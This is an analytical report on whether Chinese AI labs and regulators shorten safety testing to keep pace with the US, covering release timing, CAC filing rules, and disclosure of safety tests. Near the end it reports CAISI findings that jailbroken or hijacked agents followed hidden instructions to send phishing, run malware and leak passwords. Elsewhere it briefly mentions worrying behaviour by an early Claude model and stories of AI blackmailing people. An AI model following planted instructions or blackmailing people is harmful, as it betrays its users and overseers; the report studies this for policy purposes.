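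Short windows are especially misleading because Chinese firms bunch their launches. Four released flagships in the week before Lunar New Year 2026, and another four between 20 and 24 April. The holiday cluster has a commercial explanation. DeepSeek had startled the market a year earlier, and The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* describes its rivals rushing to take the spotlight, or at least to avoid a second surprise. Anyone who measured the interval between Chinese releases only in February would have mistaken holiday marketing for a change in policy.

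A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one adds. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically compiled tally that may contain errors, found that ten labs together released a model every 17.4 days in 2023 and every 4.3 days in 2025. It also found that the average gap between models that took first place on one benchmark index fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. If these figures are roughly right, part of the recent rush consists of models that don't advance the frontier, and a lab could reasonably test those less.

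### From the end of training to release

Between training and launch, a model usually goes through these stages:

1. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict a very large collection of text and other data.
2. In later training, often called post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests.
3. In internal use, the developer's own staff work with early versions.
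4. In outside testing, selected partners or government institutes such as CAISI examine a version close to the final one.
5. At release, the developer opens the model to customers or publishes its weights.

The stages overlap. Staff may be using one version while researchers train the next, and post-training can go on until days before launch. "The end of training" could therefore mean the end of pretraining or the moment when the developer stops changing the model. Measuring from the end of pretraining gives a longer interval that includes much work unrelated to safety. Measuring from the last change captures the final checks but misses problems that staff found and fixed earlier. An observer can use either starting point, as long as it is the same for every model.

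A release can also have several dates. DeepSeek put out V4 as a preview in April 2026. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported the official version of V4-Flash on 31 July, and V4-Pro followed on 13 August. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but, according to 田邉 (2026), in *AI モデルのコモディティ化は進むのか*, published the weights and technical report 11 days later. The relevant date is when the weights go online for the risk that someone strips out an open-weight model's safeguards, and the preview date for the risk that customers misuse the model through the developer's own service.

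Launch dates are public and the rest mostly are not, so observers fall back on substitutes:

| Substitute | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Stated data cutoff (the date of the latest training text) | Pretraining on that text ended later, so the time from cutoff to launch is a maximum | A developer may collect its data months before training ends, or build several releases on one old base model |
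| System card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) | Sometimes gives the date of an early version or a test | The date on the cover is normally the launch date, and later corrections can change the text |
| Filing date in China | Shows that a company had a service to submit to the regulator by then | The filing covers a service, and the company may later change the model behind it |

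The data cutoff doesn't show when pretraining ended, though it is the most tempting of these to use because many developers state one. If a model has a January cutoff and launches in July, pretraining might have ended in February, leaving five months for everything else, or in June, leaving one. If the lab then releases an update of the same base model in September, the time from cutoff to launch grows to eight months, although the lab may have spent only two weeks checking the update.

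An observer should also save the first version of a system card, since developers can revise it and a sentence added three weeks after launch isn't evidence of what the developer knew at launch. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a correction of 25 June that changes the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document.

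### Documented cases

Mythos Preview is one of the few models with a publicly known date for a step before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company opened an early version to internal use on 24 February, after an alignment review, which checks for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic released the model to selected partners 42 days later, on 7 April. In June it released a new model in two configurations, including Fable 5 for general use. Counting that release as the launch of Mythos Preview would wrongly put the interval at more than three months.

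How Anthropic used those 42 days is more informative than the number itself. The review before internal use took 24 hours and was a new step for the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic judged the final one greatly improved. Some of the safety work therefore consisted of using the model for weeks and fixing what went wrong. A lab that ran every formal test but cut those weeks would lose that work, and its list of completed tests would not show the loss.

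The dates for Google's Gemini 4 give only an upper limit on the time from training to launch. Google began pretraining in July 2026, calling it its most ambitious run so far, and outsiders mostly expected the model around the end of the year. 机器之心's *刚刚，谷歌发布最强模型Gemini 4 Carbon！荣登榜首* (2026) reported the release of Gemini 4 Carbon early on 29 October, Beijing time. If Carbon came from that run, Google did all its training and testing in at most four months. If pretraining took two months, Google had at most two months for post-training and every check before launch, and possibly much less.

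The Chinese cases are harder to use because the dates for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 only show how long each company took to go from a first public version to a later one. Neither case includes a date from before the public first saw the model, so neither measures the time available for testing. An observer therefore can't compare them with the 42 days for Mythos Preview or treat Moonshot's 11 days for Kimi K3 as the length of its safety testing.

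In the best-known report of shortened testing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI, an American lab, had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with the six months of testing for GPT-4 and identifies o3 as the model testers had only days to examine. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests and fewer resources. Both articles summarise the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

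If the account is accurate, OpenAI fell below its own earlier practice and probably saved time by doing so. But the case does not meet the other conditions for a state trading safety for speed. OpenAI was not in a lagging country, the competitors it reportedly wanted to keep pace with (Meta, Google and xAI) were all American, and nothing in the report suggests that Washington asked for shorter tests. The case shows that competition among firms can shorten testing in a country that is ahead, so a similar report about a Chinese lab would not by itself show that the gap between the countries was the cause. Outsiders could not have learned from release dates alone that testers had days instead of months. They learned it because people talked to a newspaper, so the absence of such reports about a Chinese lab would be weak evidence that its testers had enough time.

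### Innocent reasons for a faster pace

AI now does part of the work of building AI. 新智元 cites company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 12 percent in May and 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, by mid-August, AI agents were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as the human researchers. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's faster releases in the second half of the year. The same tools can write and run safety tests, so a check that once took a team several weeks might take a few days. Automation helps least with problems that nobody thought to test for, which Anthropic found through weeks of ordinary use.

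Smaller updates also shorten the interval. Segreto argues that the latest halving came partly from a one-time change, in which labs stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them when ready. A developer that has already tested a base model may need to recheck only what changed. But modest retraining can produce a large change in ability. DeepSeek said that after it repeated only the post-training, V4-Flash was much better at agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, and beat the preview of V4-Pro. An observer should judge an update by its test results, since the developer's label can make it sound minor.

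More efficient software probably plays a part as well. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a forum post, suggests that it lets labs fit more training cycles into each quarter. But Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year in a sample of 38 frontier models released since 2020, and argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Both can be true if labs start new runs before old ones finish, or release several models from one run. Gemini 4's whole cycle took less than four months, which suggests that a leading lab no longer needs a very long run to produce a new flagship.

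Commercial pressure can speed up releases even when the national gap plays no part, though that doesn't make it harmless. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, describes competition shortening launch cycles in both the United States and China, even though frequent new models may worsen the companies' already weak profits. Segreto thinks a lab that slowed down would lose paying customers within a quarter.

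### When a shorter interval would be a warning

All of these explanations become harder to accept if the interval shrinks while the amount of testing a model needs goes up. Suppose a Chinese lab launched its 2025 model 60 days after staff began using it, and 30 of those days went on safety tests. In 2026 it publishes the weights of a model with much stronger hacking ability after only 20 days. The lab's own policy calls for the old tests plus a new hacking test that takes three weeks. Even if the lab ran the tests side by side, it would need 30 days at the old speed. Either it made its testing faster or it left something out. (These numbers are invented.)

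The lab could answer the suspicion by showing that software now runs the old tests in a week and the new one in ten days. If it couldn't, the suspicion would be reasonable, but only about that lab's standard and not yet about the state. The likelihood ratio is higher here than for a run of quick releases alone, because AI-assisted coding or a minor update would seldom make a more dangerous model need less testing than its predecessor. It would be higher still if the lab had delayed earlier launches to follow its policy.

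It also matters which stage got shorter. If a lab halves its pretraining time but still tests for a month, its release cadence will rise even though it has given up no testing time. If it instead cuts testing from a month to a week and trains for as long as before, other delays may keep its cadence unchanged. One well-dated interval from training to launch is therefore more useful to an observer than a long list of release dates.

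To judge whether the capability gap explains a shorter interval, the observer should compare changes in China and the United States over the same months. If American labs cut their average interval from 60 days to 40 and Chinese labs cut theirs from 60 to 30, shared tools and methods could account for 20 days of the Chinese reduction. Only the other 10 need an explanation specific to China. The timing would suggest the gap if Chinese labs shortened their intervals soon after a major American launch, and domestic competition if they did so before Lunar New Year or just after a Chinese rival's release.

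## Tracking changes in filing and approval rules

A government can also shorten the time before launch by requiring less of developers. Rule changes are useful evidence because officials publish them with dates and because they can show the state's part in a drop in safety. In China, the main rules to watch are those that require developers to file a public AI service with the internet regulator before launch.

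### How filing works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) runs the filing system under measures it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and any system a company uses without offering it to the mainland public. A lab can therefore train a model of any ability and use it in-house without filing.

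Among public services, only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment. The law firm Morrison Foerster traces this category to a 2018 regulation on services such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. The category is broad in practice, and Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the compliance consultancy AppInChina, lists chatbots, image generators, AI search and coding assistants among the products likely to need filing.

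A full filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company consults the CAC office in the province where it is registered, because requirements vary between provinces.
2. It documents the model and its training data, and tests the model's safety.
3. It submits the results and gives officials accounts on a working version. If a safeguard described on paper is missing from the product, the company has to fix it, which is a common cause of delay.
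4. The service completes its filing with the national CAC and receives a number, which the company must display.

Sabio says the whole process can take up to several months, with no guaranteed deadline. Many products also need a separate filing for their algorithms, an arrangement Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

A company that builds on someone else's filed model faces lighter requirements. If its application calls the model directly through a programming interface (API), the company only has to register the application with the local CAC office. The company remains responsible for its own content controls, privacy practices and complaint handling. If it changes the model's weights, or runs an open-source model independently, it will generally need a full filing.

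### What the assessment covers

The assessment mostly covers content. The developer has to show where its training data came from and how it filtered out illegal material. It then tests the model's output for unlawful content, discrimination, privacy violations and factual errors. The tests include both questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer, because refusing too often also counts against it. The technical baseline, a 2025 national standard, adds checks for backdoors and software vulnerabilities.

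The rules, as Sabio describes them, do not require a developer to measure how well its model could break into a company's network, help someone make a pathogen or evade human control. A test for unlawful output might cover part of this, for example by checking that a chatbot refuses to write malware. But a model that refuses may still have the ability, which matters most if its weights are public. An institute under China's industry ministry began building a new safety benchmark in July 2026 with much the same emphasis. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

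The 2023 measures regulate services and do not mention weights offered for download. A company that runs a downloaded model for the Chinese public must file its own service, so the duty falls on the operator. On this reading, a lab that published weights and ran no public service would not have to file. The best-known Chinese labs do run public services and have filed them, but filing doesn't let the regulator decide whether the weights should go online.

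Filing records are also a poor guide to new versions of a model. Developers are supposed to reassess a service after a material update and to report changes to their filing. The regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), records only one changed filing in two months, out of more than a thousand services. Chinese labs update their models much more often, so either most updates don't count as changes to the filing, or developers aren't reporting them.

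### Coding a rule change

An observer can code each change as looser, tighter or neutral on four dimensions:

- Scope is the range of developers, models and activities that the rule covers.
- Evidence is what a developer has to show, such as test results or records of training data.
- Timing covers whether the developer must act before launch, how long officials take and how quickly it must correct a fault.
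- Penalty is what happens to a developer that doesn't comply.

The observer should also record the rule's legal status, because a draft is not binding, and its subject, because rules on political content and hacking ability protect against different harms. The observer should not add the codes into a single score, because one exemption for the country's strongest models could matter more than tighter paperwork for all the others.

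Whether a new rule counts as a loosening can depend on the baseline. A final rule may be looser than its draft but tighter than the rules it replaced, so the observer should compare it with both.

### The softening of 2023

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final version in July. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft, which makes a direct comparison possible:

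| Dimension | April draft | July final version | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the measures | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and public services | Exempts work not offered to the mainland public | Looser |
| Scope of the assessment | Any provider, before it serves the public | Only services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Evidence | Output must be "true and accurate" | Developers must take effective measures to increase accuracy | Looser |
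| Timing | Retraining or similar steps within three months to stop banned content recurring | Prompt correction, plus a report to the authorities | Mixed |
| Penalty | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | No fine of its own, though officials can suspend a service | Looser |

The change on research may be smaller than it looks, because the Chinese sentence in the draft can also be read as covering only products meant for the public. On that reading, the final version clarified the scope more than it narrowed it. Other changes mattered a good deal. Nobody knew how to build a language model that never made a false statement, so strict enforcement of the draft could have kept the whole industry off the market.

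The timing is consistent with the suspicion that Beijing traded safety for speed. The draft rules appeared four weeks after GPT-4, and Beijing softened them while the gap in Epoch AI's series was growing toward its widest point.

But the case for a trade is weak on the first condition, which requires a safety measure to have fallen below an earlier standard. The April text was only a proposal, and the July measures were stricter than the rules in force in spring 2023 because they gave chatbot providers new duties. The provisions that Beijing weakened also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Most concerned accuracy, data quality and paperwork, and the draft did not require tests for dangerous abilities.

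Officials often soften draft rules after a consultation because companies object to them. Suppose softening had an 80 percent chance if Beijing was trading safety for speed and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which would raise a 30 percent probability that Beijing was making that trade to about 36 percent. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the 2023 softening strong evidence.

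### The record since 2025

The later changes point mostly towards tighter rules, although several of them don't bind anyone yet:

| Date | Change | Status | Code | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Comprehensive AI law delayed | No law in force | Delay, with no existing rule loosened | AI in general |
| September 2025 | Labels required on AI-generated content | In force | Tighter on scope and evidence | Content |
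| Late 2025 | AI clauses in the Cybersecurity Law | In force | Tighter, in general terms | AI in general |
| July 2026 | Rules for AI companions | In force | Tighter on scope and evidence | Services that imitate people |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | No binding change | AI risks in general |
| October 2026 | Export controls on AI technologies | Draft | Tighter on scope | Technology transfer |
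| November 2026 | Safety standards for the whole AI life cycle | Announced | Tighter if adopted | Safety, with no published text |

The delay to China's AI law is ambiguous evidence that the country gave up a safety measure to compete in the AI race. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). By early 2025 the legislature planned only further research on the subject. MLex, a regulatory news service, described this as caution amid industry calls for growth and technological rivalry with the United States. But this is a journalist's interpretation, and the calls for growth would explain the delay as well as the rivalry would.

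Calling the law "shelved" also overstates what happened. BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* reports that it stayed on the legislature's 2025 work plan as a preliminary project. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean* calls this the first confirmation that China was drafting such a law. The legislature's plan for 2026, quoted in 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), was less definite and left AI among the projects the legislature would review if circumstances allowed.

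Passing the law wouldn't necessarily tighten the rules, so an observer should wait for the text before classifying it. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar interviewed by 法治日报, wants legislation to put innovation first and give companies room to make mistakes. He also wants to move security assessments from ministry rules into a higher level of law, which would give them more force.

While the law was pending, officials added duties elsewhere. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that combined support for AI research with stronger monitoring of security risks, and the revised law now has AI provisions. New rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. According to Yin and colleagues, companion services that reach thresholds such as a million registered users must undergo a security assessment, and app stores must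 check a service's compliance before listing it. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) judge that the regulatory system that began with algorithm rules in 2022 is largely in place.

Enforcement increased too. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The campaign's targets included failure to file. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content. This enforcement suggests that the government still cares about its rules, though content was again a main concern.

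Framework 3.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2026, has a broader subject but no legal force. Morrison Foerster lists it among non-mandatory standards and says it continues the approach of version 2.0, from a year earlier, by sorting AI risks into categories and recommending measures against them. Observers could still compare later practice with its recommendations and treat them as the state's own stated standard, because the CAC oversees the committee that wrote them.

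The proposed export controls would put published weights under a kind of state oversight that filing doesn't provide. On 16 October two ministries proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, and took comments until 15 November. The draft is narrower than the reported plan to restrict overseas access to China's top models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Transferring the technology abroad, or running it on servers there, would be controlled, but open-source releases would get automatic licences.

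The draft is therefore stricter on scope, but perhaps only slightly stricter on timing. An automatic licence need not delay a release, and nothing in the published explanation makes the licence depend on tests for dangerous abilities. The government cited concerns about misuse and human control, but a country would also want such rules if it only wanted to keep valuable technology at home. A stricter rule here is therefore weak evidence of caution, and a looser one would be similarly weak evidence of recklessness.

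The standards announced in November bear most directly on the safety debate. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the entire AI life cycle and faster work on the law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, links the standards to fears that AI could escape human control but gives no timetable. If the standards applied to development as well as public services, they could cover the in-house models that are exempt from filing.

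### Why the filing count keeps rising

The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed filing, and the total has quadrupled in less than two years. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the 2024 figures, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figures. The table's 2026 figures come from the CAC's two-monthly notices, as reported by Digital Policy Alert, 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and from the CAC's own text for October.

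| End of | Services filed, total | New since previous row | New per month | Applications registered, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 (in 2024) | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 37 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 24 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 36 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 60 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 62 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 67 | 955 |

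A cumulative total can show that review got laxer only if the number and quality of applicants stayed the same. The notices give the number of completed filings, but not how many companies applied, failed or gave up. Suppose 100 companies apply in one year and officials pass 80, then 200 apply the next year and officials pass 120. New filings rise by half even though the pass rate falls from 80 percent to 60 percent.

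China has had more potential applicants. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an official count of 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. In the same period, 240 services completed filing, about 8 percent more than the half-yearly average for 2025. The comparison is rough because most of the new companies will never need to file, but it does not suggest that filings grew faster than the industry.

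Stricter enforcement can also raise the number of filings, since a company that once ignored the rules may file when the CAC starts taking products down. New kinds of products add to the number as well, such as the seven services that run on mobile phones in the July and August filings, including Apple Intelligence.

The mix of filings has also shifted towards registration, the lighter route. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, while 133 services completed full filing. At the end of 2024 there was about one registered application for every three filed services, and by October 2026 there were about three for every four. This shift could reduce the scrutiny an average product gets without any change in the rules. It is also to be expected as companies switch from building their own models to buying access to someone else's.

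Processing time would be a better sign than the count. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing cut the average to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance. If the guidance leads applicants to submit complete documents, officials can check just as much in less time. To tell whether checks have weakened, an observer would need the pass rate, the number of test questions and the share of applications sent back for correction, before and after the change. Some suspicion is reasonable because local officials treat filings as an economic achievement. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) promotes the city's 30 percent share of the national total, and an office that advertises its number of approvals may be reluctant to refuse applications.

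### Loosening in Europe and the United States

Loosening rules would be a useful sign that a lagging state is rushing if only lagging states did it. The European Union, which also trails the United States, loosened some of its rules in 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

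Of the four dimensions, this change loosens timing, but it is poor evidence of a race to the frontier. High-risk duties depend mainly on how a company uses AI, and an unsafe hiring tool doesn't help Europe catch up with the best American models. The Commission had also argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Other parts of the Act went ahead in August 2026. New transparency rules took effect, as 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported, and the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

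The United States loosened its rules while it was ahead, after a change of president. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. If a lagging government had cancelled such a rule, an observer would probably have called it a clear case of trading safety for speed.

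American policy then moved partway back towards oversight. By August 2026 the government had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, while the White House said that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests. Illinois had enacted its own AI safety law in July. A voluntary federal test can become a de facto approval regime if developers believe that skipping it would lose them contracts or lead to stricter laws. An observer who tracked only binding rules would miss both that kind of tightening and informal loosening, such as a Chinese official telling a lab that it needn't wait.

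Laggards are therefore not the only states that loosen their rules. Three jurisdictions are too few to estimate how often laggards and leaders do so, but the American case alone makes a repeal or postponement a weaker indicator.

### Economic conditions and political control

A rival explanation is that Beijing adjusts its AI rules in response to the economy and its need for political control more than to its gap with the United States. If so, when officials want growth, they would relax rules that cost companies money, but they would keep the rules that protect the Communist Party regardless of the economy.

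In 2023, Beijing relaxed its accuracy requirements and narrowed the range of services that needed an assessment, but the final measures still required services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and banned content inciting subversion or separatism. They also let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they broke Chinese rules. The narrower assessment requirement still covered the services with the most political potential, because services were included based on their influence over public opinion. The advocacy group Human Rights in China, in *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of Chinese AI systems. A government willing to drop any obstacle to speed would have had good reason to start with the political requirements, because developers spend time building filters and question sets to meet them.

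The gap could still have influenced the parts that Beijing did relax. Growth and catching up are hard to separate as motives when AI is one of the industries officials want to grow, but comparing AI with other industries could help. If Beijing eased rules for video games and online shopping in the same months as AI rules, the economy is the more likely cause. The gap is the more likely cause if Beijing eased only AI rules, did so soon after an American breakthrough, and gave the most help to the labs closest to the frontier.

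The changes in 2026 fit poorly with the claim that a wider gap reliably makes the government careless, which would predict looser rules. In late November, Chinese models were possibly falling up to nine months behind, according to one report. Beijing had just announced new safety standards and was enforcing its existing rules more strictly. Announcing standards is easy, however, and these may turn out to be weak or arrive late.

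China could let its labs skip every test for dangerous abilities without loosening its filing rules, because those rules never required the tests. A change in the rules could reveal this if the life-cycle standards included the tests. If a published draft required tests for hacking ability before release, and the final version dropped that requirement for frontier labs shortly after an American launch, that would be much stronger evidence of trading safety for speed than anything in the record so far.

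## Measuring safety testing before release

China's filing rules do not require tests for dangerous abilities, so a Chinese developer mostly decides for itself whether to run them. Outsiders can't watch it decide. They can try to measure four things, which people often lump together as "safety testing":

- Tests done are the checks that a developer, or someone working for it, ran before release.
- Tests published are the results that the developer made public for a particular model.
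- Behaviour is how the released model acts when other people test it.
- Promises are what the developer has said it will test, and what it has said it will do if the results are bad.

To show that a developer lowered its safety standard, an observer needs to know what tests it ran. Developers rarely let outsiders see those tests, so most of the evidence concerns publication, behaviour and promises.

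### How the measures come apart

A country can test models without telling the public much. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, CAICT made most results anonymous, so outsiders usually can't match a result to a model. American disclosure has limits too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outsiders who test a model before release may need the company's approval to publish, and OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include.

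Publication can also change while testing stays the same. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, argues that stories of AI blackmailing people bring a company more attention than a product launch, because readers take danger as a sign of advanced technology. A lab that noticed this might start publishing frightening results it used to keep private. A lab could also test more but publish a smaller share of its results. For example, if it begins testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, it has good reason to keep the details private.

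Behaviour depends on training as much as on testing. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and never check how well the training worked. It can also test thoroughly, find a weakness and release the model anyway.

Safety pledges can change independently of testing, and in 2026 the clearest changes were among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that its panel shares those worries. This is a reason for caution about its grades,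 but anyone can verify a change to a published pledge by comparing the two versions.

These pledges were about pausing, so a company could drop one and still run every test it ran before. But if a lab deletes a test from its policy before skipping it, the lab still complies with its current policy. An observer would need the old policy to see that the lab no longer meets its earlier standard.

### The SemiAnalysis count

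*Beijing will not pace the frontier*, released in October 2026 by the California technology research firm SemiAnalysis, contains the largest count of published tests. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including four large technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a result only if it could match a published safety evaluation to that specific model, so general statements about safety did not count.

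| Developers | Releases | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Large firms | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

Nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had a safety test result available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The other 22 results came out later. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

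The count of nine is a lower bound on testing before release, because a developer may test a model in May, release it in June and publish the results in July. SemiAnalysis warns that companies could have tested privately, and some certainly ran the content tests that filing requires.

SemiAnalysis also cautions that model variants can distort the percentages a good deal. If a company releases one model in six sizes and publishes safety test results only for the largest, it gets credit for one release in six. A rival that releases only the largest size and publishes the same test gets credit for all of its releases. This may explain part of the difference between large firms and start-ups, since the large firms released about 135 models each and the start-ups about 63. Counting model families instead of individual releases would be fairer to companies that release many sizes.

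Even if every percentage were exact, the count would establish a low level of disclosure and not a decline. It pools almost six years of releases, and very different histories could produce the same total. In this invented example, both histories end with 31 results from 857 releases:

| History | Releases up to 2024 | Results | Releases since 2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure improving | 257 | 1 (0.4%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
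| Disclosure collapsing | 257 | 25 (9.7%) | 600 | 6 (1%) |

A yearly series would show whether safety testing had collapsed or improved, and so whether the record supports or undermines the view that falling behind makes developers careless. The series would have to give every model the same amount of time, for instance by counting only results published within 30 days of launch. Otherwise the newest models would look worst because their developers had had less time to publish, which is a serious problem when most of the known results came after launch.

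An American count made by the same rule, with the same treatment of variants, is also missing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer thought even their reports explained poorly how a given test related to a given risk. The three in seven is a share of companies and SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent is a share of releases, so the two figures should not be compared. A matched count would probably still favour the leading American labs, which routinely publish system cards at launch, but it would be most useful for comparing how disclosure changed in the two countries over the same months.

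Developers that tested carefully but saw no reason to publish their results would produce the same low figure, so the 3.6 percent is very weak evidence about how carefully developers test. It is even weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions, because companies decide what to publish.

### What outside testers found

Anyone can test a model once it is public, so outside tests are the best source on behaviour. The most quoted result comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In tests that used a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared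 with 8 percent for the American reference models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

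TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. The DeepSeek results therefore exclude any filters the company puts around its service. CAISI can't have tested GPT-5 or Opus 4 this way, because their weights are not public. This makes gpt-oss, which anyone can download, the fairest American comparison, but the headline figure of 8 percent averages it with the others. The test is still realistic for open-weight models, since people who download them don't get the developer's filters.

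CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", the conclusion the department wanted. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers could repeat the tests and embarrass CAISI if it had made serious errors.

The 94 percent figure can't show a decline because it compares DeepSeek with American firms, not with its own past. The same evaluation does contain a small hint of decline. CAISI called R1-0528, from May 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model, even though V3.1 came out that August. This is weak evidence, since it involves only two models and the difference could have technical causes.

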